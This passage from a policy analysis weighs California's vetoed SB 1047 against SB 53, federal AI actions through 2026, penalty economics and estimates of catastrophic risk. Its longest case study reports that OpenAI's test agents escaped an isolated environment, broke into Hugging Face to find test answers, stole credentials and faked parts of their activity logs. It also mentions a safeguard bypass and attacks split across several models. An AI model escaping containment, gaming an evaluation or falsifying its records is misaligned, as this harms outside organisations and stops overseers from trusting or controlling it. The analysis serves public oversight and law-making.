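Critics can fairly reply that states agreed only because they gave up SB 1047's most disputed duty. The Carnegie Endowment observed in July 2025 that state bills had moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. If Newsom had signed the bill and other states had copied it, juries in different states might have disagreed about what reasonable care requires. Developers already face that uncertainty under ordinary negligence law, but more state laws requiring reasonable care would have added to it.

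Thierer's main objection is that one or two large states end up setting the rules for the whole country, because national companies follow the strictest state. If every state copied California, developers would no longer face a patchwork of rules, but this objection would be stronger, because people in Texas would live with the results of a law they had no vote on. Texans do vote for Congress, which can override California, so the objection is most convincing as a reason for Congress to act.

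### What Washington did

After the veto, Lofgren said that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance", according to the House Science Committee Democrats. Others pressed the bill's opponents on this point. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) quotes a letter reminding them that they had cited federal work as an alternative to the bill.

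Much of that work soon disappeared. OpenAI's letter had relied on President Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The letter had also named three bills in Congress, but none became law before the session ended that month. The bills would not have replaced SB 1047 even if they had passed, because they supported research, education and the U.S. AI Safety Institute but did not require developers to test anything.

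| Date | Federal action | Demands on developers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Senate removes a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill, 99–1 | None | None |
| December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | None | None unless a court agrees or Congress acts |
| June 2026 | Executive order on testing frontier models | Voluntary access for the government before release | None |
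| June 2026 | Export controls on Anthropic's models | Anthropic withdraws two models | None |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act introduced in the House | Audits, incident reports and risk frameworks, if passed | Uniform national standards, if passed |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft bill | Duty of care, if passed | Overrides state AI laws, if passed |

The proposed federal moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. California legislators from both parties argued that it might be unconstitutional, according to the California Assembly Democrats' *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). They cited *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to pass laws. But the same decision lets Congress give private companies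 a federal right to operate free of state rules, so a carefully worded moratorium would probably have survived a court challenge.

Republicans tried again in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When that failed too, Trump signed an executive order in December that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Baker Botts explains that the task force cannot displace a state law by itself. The Commerce Department first has to identify and refer the law, and the Justice Department then has to win in court.

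The order named only one state law, Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). That law is meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a suit against it by Elon Musk's xAI. This appears to be the federal government's first attempt to overturn a state AI law since the order, according to the law firm Proskauer. The department argues that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Even a complete victory on that ground would not threaten SB 53, which has no rules on discrimination, and the government does not appear to have sued over SB 53.

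### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the administration issued an executive order directing a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The framework was voluntary. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that it had to be, because the president cannot create a compulsory licence for AI models without authority from Congress.

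The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". Anthropic withdrew both models on 12 June and restored them on 1 July. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government apparently acted because Amazon had reported a way around the model's safeguards. The government had not run a formal testing process or set a threshold for when a model was too dangerous to release.

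The episode supports OpenAI's view that the federal government has powers that states lack. California could not have restricted foreign users. Under SB 1047, its Attorney General would have had to persuade a court before stopping a release, while a federal department acted much faster.

The administration's voluntary framework also undermines OpenAI's claim that federal policy would bring "clarity and certainty". SB 1047 set out its duties in a public text, and a developer could have defended itself before a judge. The administration finished the framework in August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. An October analysis in Lawfare also called the result a licensing system in practice. Developers who had opposed SB 1047 partly because its standards were vague now had to meet standards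 that the public could not read.

### Whether to wait for Congress

By early December 2026, more than two years after the veto, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. This supports Wiener's prediction, but perhaps less strongly than his supporters think. If a legislator in 2024 had given Congress a 25 percent chance of passing such a law each year, the chance of two years without one would still have been 56 percent, and the average wait would have been four years. Even someone fairly optimistic about Congress therefore had reason to want a state law in the meantime.

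The opponents' best reply is that a temporary law has lasting costs, because companies build their compliance around it and states rarely repeal laws they no longer need. But a federal statute could remove SB 1047's duties at once. Developers would then lose only the money they had already spent on plans and audits, and much of that work would also count towards a similar federal law.

Congress now has serious proposals. In July 2026 Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts among its original cosponsors. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Targeted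 News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November. The full text is still to come.

The Senate draft would go further. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it combines a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models. SB 1047's opponents had called its duty of care too much for a state to impose, and SB 53 left it out. If Congress passes the draft, it will adopt the vetoed bill's central idea and add a stronger enforcement power.

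Both proposals would give the industry uniform national rules in return for new duties. State laws probably helped make this bargain possible, because companies have less to gain from a federal law when there are no state rules for it to override. The OpenAI intrusion and the capabilities of the newest models also gave Congress reasons to act.

News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported in late September that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's main dangers before the midterm elections, and it did not. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Trump could veto a standard he disliked.

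New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* argues for state action on the grounds that there is almost no lasting federal law on AI, so the choice between one coherent federal law and a patchwork of state laws is a false one. This argument applies to the 2025 moratorium, which would have left a gap in the law, but less well to the bills now before Congress. How well it applies to each bill depends on how the duties the bill would impose compare with those it would remove.

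Congress can set minimum requirements and let states add to them, or it can bar states from going further. Barring stricter state laws gives developers one set of rules, but it leaves Californians with less protection than they have now if the federal duties are weak. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Such an expiry date puts pressure on Congress to review its rules, but developers would have to plan for state laws to apply again.

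Congress could also divide authority over frontier AI as the Clean Air Act does for car emissions. The Act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but California can ask for permission to set stricter ones, and other states may then choose between the federal standards and California's. Lofgren and Eshoo said they had defended California's exemptions under the Act. A similar arrangement for frontier models would let California respond to a new danger before Congress did, and developers would face at most two sets of rules.

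## How much catastrophic risk the final bill would have removed

The benefit of a law like SB 1047 depends on how many disasters it prevents, whichever government passes it. It prevents a disaster only if it leads somebody to act differently, for example by adding a safeguard or delaying a release. SB 1047 could have done this in six ways, each dependent on conditions the bill could not guarantee.

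| Route | What it could change | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | A developer adds safeguards so that it won't have to pay later | It expects to lose in court, and it could afford to pay for the harm |
| Planning before training | Security and shutdown rules exist before the model does | Managers use the plan when they make decisions |
| Ban on release | A dangerous model stays private | Tests reveal the danger, and the developer or a court acts in time |
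| Audits | An outsider finds neglected precautions | The auditor is competent, and the company lets nothing important stay hidden |
| Incident reports | The state and other companies learn from a near miss | The developer notices it, and somebody acts on the report |
| Whistleblowers | The state hears what managers leave out | An employee recognises the danger and is willing to report it |

The state would often have learned that a model was dangerous too late to use the ban on release, which looks like the bill's most direct way to reduce catastrophic risk. Under the final bill, the Attorney General would have received a developer's safety protocol before training, but the developer's assessment of the finished model would have come in a compliance statement due up to 30 days after release. A court could then still have ordered the company to withdraw a hosted model, but not an open-weight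 one. Before release, the ban would have depended mainly on the developer's honesty or an employee's warning.

Employees' warnings were also the cheapest way for the bill to reduce risk, and the only one that covered models below its thresholds. The bill protected contractors, unpaid safety advisers and corporate officers as well as employees, and the Attorney General could publish a complaint if that served the public interest. SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

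The best recent evidence that incident reports are useful comes from a voluntary disclosure. After OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems, Kyla Guru of Anthropic told legislators at a hearing (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Anthropic could learn from OpenAI's mistake because OpenAI had made it public. SB 1047's reports would have gone to the Attorney General, so other companies would have benefited only if that office passed the lessons on.

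### What the August amendments gave up

In July 2024 Anthropic told Wiener in a letter that it would support the bill if he amended it. The company wanted less enforcement before any harm and more deterrence. Developers would be free to design their own safety plans but liable if a poor plan led to a catastrophe. Wiener adopted many of its suggestions. In August Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh" its costs, but that it was not certain.

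The largest concession was giving up the power to fine a developer before a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. Such fines matter most for duties that a company can neglect without anyone noticing, such as keeping proper test records. A court order deters this neglect only weakly, because it mostly requires the company to do what it already had to do.

Wiener also dropped the Frontier Model Division, which left the Attorney General's lawyers to interpret technical reports without a specialist regulator. As thezvi notes, he moved specific tests from before training to before release. That was sensible, but it left a gap during training and evaluation, when a model may already be able to do damage.

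In return, the amendments required developers to publish their protocols and let courts issue injunctions without proof of harm. The final bill therefore kept more enforcement before harm occurred than a law based purely on deterrence would have.

Some people who wanted stronger regulation thought the final bill was too weak. Weil, for example, still wanted strict liability. thezvi accepted that the compromises made the bill less effective, but called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". OpenAI, the AI Alliance and the venture capital association still thought it was too strong. Their complaints about uncertain liability mostly concerned the duty of reasonable care and the release ban. Removing those two provisions would have left a law much like SB 53, with little power to stop a company that openly accepted a large risk.

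### What a penalty can deter

If a developer spent just over $100 million on computing to train a model, the maximum civil penalty for a first violation would be about $10 million, which is small compared with the other sums involved.

| Sum | Amount | $10 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest critical harm measured by damage | $500 million | 2% |
| Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 0.06% |
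| An invented catastrophe | $100 billion | 0.01% |

Anthropic's revenue, which Fortune reported from a securities filing, comes to about $10 million every 80 minutes. A company this size may spend far more than $100 million on a training run, but even a $100 million penalty on a $1 billion run would equal only about 13 hours of revenue. The state could also have argued that a developer had broken several duties, and each violation after the first carried a penalty of up to 30 percent of the run's computing cost. Four violations on a $100 million run could then have brought penalties of up to $100 million, a fifth of the damage in the smallest critical harm.

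Damages matter much more than penalties. The $2 million safeguard in the negligence example cuts the chance of a $500 million loss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If the developer were certain to lose in court after a disaster, the safeguard would save it an expected $2.5 million in damages and $50,000 in penalties. The damages alone would give it reason to buy the safeguard, and victims could already claim damages for many kinds of harm without SB 1047.

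But a company seldom expects to lose every case. If it thinks it has a 50 percent chance of losing, the expected saving falls to about $1.3 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. If the protocols, test records and audit reports required by the bill make carelessness easier to prove and raise that chance to 80 percent, the saving rises to $2.04 million and the company buys the safeguard. In this example, those records deter the company far more than the fine does.

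Deterrence is weaker when the harm exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a company could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt, and a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. The figures in the table are for a company that would lose in court, and they leave out the penalty.

| Cost of the disaster | Expected loss prevented each year | Expected saving for the company |
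|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 million | $5 million |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $10 million |

Once damages exceed $20 billion, the company saves no more by preventing a larger disaster. Liability therefore gives it no financial reason to spend more than $10 million a year on the safeguard, even when other people would gain $500 million from it. Managers may still take more care because they value their reputations and their lives.

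SB 1047 partly dealt with this problem. A court could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to unreasonably avoid liability, so a developer could not safely have put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with no money. But the bill did not require developers to carry insurance. The deterrence that Anthropic preferred is therefore weakest against the largest disasters, so preventing those depends mostly on precautions taken before any harm occurs.

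### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of how those precautions might have worked. OpenAI (2026) was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and ran them as agents in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test, although OpenAI had not told them to do either.

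One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. The other, which did most of the damage, was a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). They obtained some of Hugging Face's internal credentials and downloaded four private collections of code, according to an OpenAI technical report. Nobody was hurt, and the known financial damage was far below $500 million.

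It is uncertain whether the bill would have covered either model, because there is no known public figure for their training compute. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26 operations, including some of OpenAI's. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* shows that OpenAI's newer models have not always needed more compute. The research model was the more capable of the two, which may make it likelier to qualify, but many of Anthropic's best models have stayed below 10^26 operations. Both models would also have had to meet the bill's $100 million cost test.

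Even if SB 1047 covered the research model, the bill's release duties and ban would not have applied while OpenAI used the model only for training and "reasonable evaluation". The Attorney General could have argued that an evaluation stopped being reasonable once OpenAI knew its agents had taken over an internal system. That argument might have failed, but several other duties had no exemption for evaluation.

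One duty was to secure the model, but that clause was mainly meant to protect it from misuse and theft, and the agents broke out from inside. A broader clause, which fits better, required developers to take reasonable care, from before training began, to implement other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks of critical harm. The state could have pointed out that, by OpenAI's own account, the monitoring it uses for public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. OpenAI could have replied that the agents exploited flaws nobody knew about, and that a break-in at one company falls far short of a critical harm.

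OpenAI would also have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but this would have made little difference because it could already stop its tests. Its on-call staff had looked into an alert on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop the test. The bill would also have required the company to describe in advance when it would order a shutdown, which might have helped more if it had given those staff a clear rule. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that Newsom has since asked experts to consider requiring a shutoff. The July incident suggests that the rules for using a shutoff matter at least as much as having one.

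If OpenAI had broken any of these duties and the violation had caused the break-in, the state could have sought a fine without proving a critical harm. Theft of property would have been enough, and copying private code might have qualified as theft.

The duty to report an incident within 72 hours also applied during evaluations. The deadline depended on when OpenAI knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

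| What OpenAI knew | Date | Report due | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team saw an agent reach the internet without permission | About 26 May | About 29 May | Six weeks before the break-in |
| An alert led staff to suspicious activity in the test | 27 June | 30 June | 11 days before |
| Staff found that someone had taken control of an internal system | 5 July | 8 July | Three days before |
| OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | Ten days after it ended |

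If the bill's reporting period had started on 20 July, the bill would have added almost nothing, because OpenAI told the public the next day. The case for 5 July is much stronger than the case for the earlier dates, because by then staff had found signs that someone had gained administrator control of the system, and a week earlier they had traced similar activity to the agents.

The Attorney General could hardly have prevented the break-in with three days' notice. But OpenAI would have had to decide whether to report, which might have brought the evidence to people with more authority. OpenAI's technical report says that leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how significant the agents' communication was. The company restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, one day before the report would have been due. A legal deadline might have led someone senior to keep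 them paused. Staff might also have concluded that nothing reportable had happened, much as they had decided on 27 June that the test could continue.

### Whether SB 53 should have caught it

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The table compares that law's definition, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), with SB 1047's.

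| Event | Reportable under SB 1047 | Reportable under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A model acts without a user's request | If this demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | If the developer loses control and someone dies or suffers injury |
| Theft or escape of a model's weights | On the same condition | If someone dies or suffers injury, for unauthorised access or theft |
| Critical failure of controls | On the same condition | No separate category |
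| A model deceives its developer to evade controls | Only if it fits another category | If it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit deception |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

SB 53 also sets a higher threshold for a catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. An earlier version covered more incidents, but legislators answered the bill's opponents by limiting some categories to events that had caused harm.

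Snow did not specify which condition the incident failed to meet. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, listed the law's compute threshold as one possibility. If that was the reason, SB 1047 would not have covered the incident either, since it used the same figure.

SB 53 excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing hacking, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly covers that kind of evaluation. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena consider deception the only category of reportable incident that might fit. When they wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. That makes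 deception easier to show, but the state would still have to prove a material increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet.

SB 1047 had a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in revealed an existing risk and did not increase it. The state could have answered that the risk rose while highly capable hacking agents were loose on the internet with stolen credentials. The state's argument seems better, so the incident would probably have been reportable if the bill covered the models.

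Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, but that depends on compute figures OpenAI has not published. He also said the bill's critics had been wrong, and he regards the veto as a mistake. In July he had still told KQED that SB 53 was a strong law, although it had not required a report. Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another House Democrat who had asked for a veto, said they did not regret opposing the bill, though Khanna still wanted federal regulation.

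Calvin made the narrower claim that SB 1047 would have allowed the state to start setting up mandatory audits. METR and Redwood could examine the incident only because OpenAI let them. They agreed to study 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and to leave out how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had a right to the unredacted materials needed for the audit and a duty to assess the company's internal controls. A yearly audit might not have come in time to prevent the break-in, but the auditor could have answered questions that OpenAI kept out of the outside investigation. Legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 that would not have taken effect until 2030.

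### What the bill could not reach

The bill would have had no effect on a dangerous model trained below its thresholds, except to protect employees who warned about it. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were probably trained below those thresholds. If they include the models in Anthropic's three incidents, SB 1047 would not have required a report on those incidents.

California could also do little about a foreign developer with no business in the state. Wiener acknowledged part of this problem in September 2026, when he told Mission Local that people could already download countless open models, many of them developed overseas. The bill's safety duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a developer's federal contract, so the bill might not have fully covered some military uses.

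Attackers can also combine models. Guru testified that some now split an attack into small steps, give the simpler ones to less capable open-weight models, and return to a frontier model to finish. If a covered model did only a minor part of the work, its developer could have argued that the model had not materially enabled the harm.

Even a careful developer of a covered model would have missed some dangers, because no available test could reveal them. Incident reports and whistleblowers could not have prevented the first disaster caused by such a danger, though they might have helped prevent a second.

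### A rough estimate

The bill's effect on catastrophic risk can be estimated by multiplying three numbers: the share of the risk that comes from models the bill covered, the share of that risk that known precautions could remove, and the chance that the bill would have led a developer to take precautions it would otherwise have skipped. Nobody has measured any of these, so the figures below are judgements.

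| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from covered models | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Part that known precautions could remove | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance that the bill changes what the developer does | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Total catastrophic risk removed | 0.4% | 3% | 12% |

The first row is well below 100 percent because of cheap and foreign models, and the second is well below 100 percent because tests miss dangers and safeguards fail. The third is low because the leading companies already took many of the precautions voluntarily and the state would have had little chance to step in before a release.

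The earlier cost calculation assumed that a law like SB 1047 would prevent one catastrophe in ten, which is close to the high estimate here. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and compliance costs $20 million a year, the law pays for itself under the middle estimate only if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is at least 0.67 percent, or about one catastrophe every 150 years. The low estimate raises that threshold to 5 percent, and the high estimate lowers it to 0.17 percent.

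These figures leave out what the state would have learned. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years, which could have improved later laws. The figures also leave out any harm the bill might have done, such as by delaying models that help people defend their computer systems.
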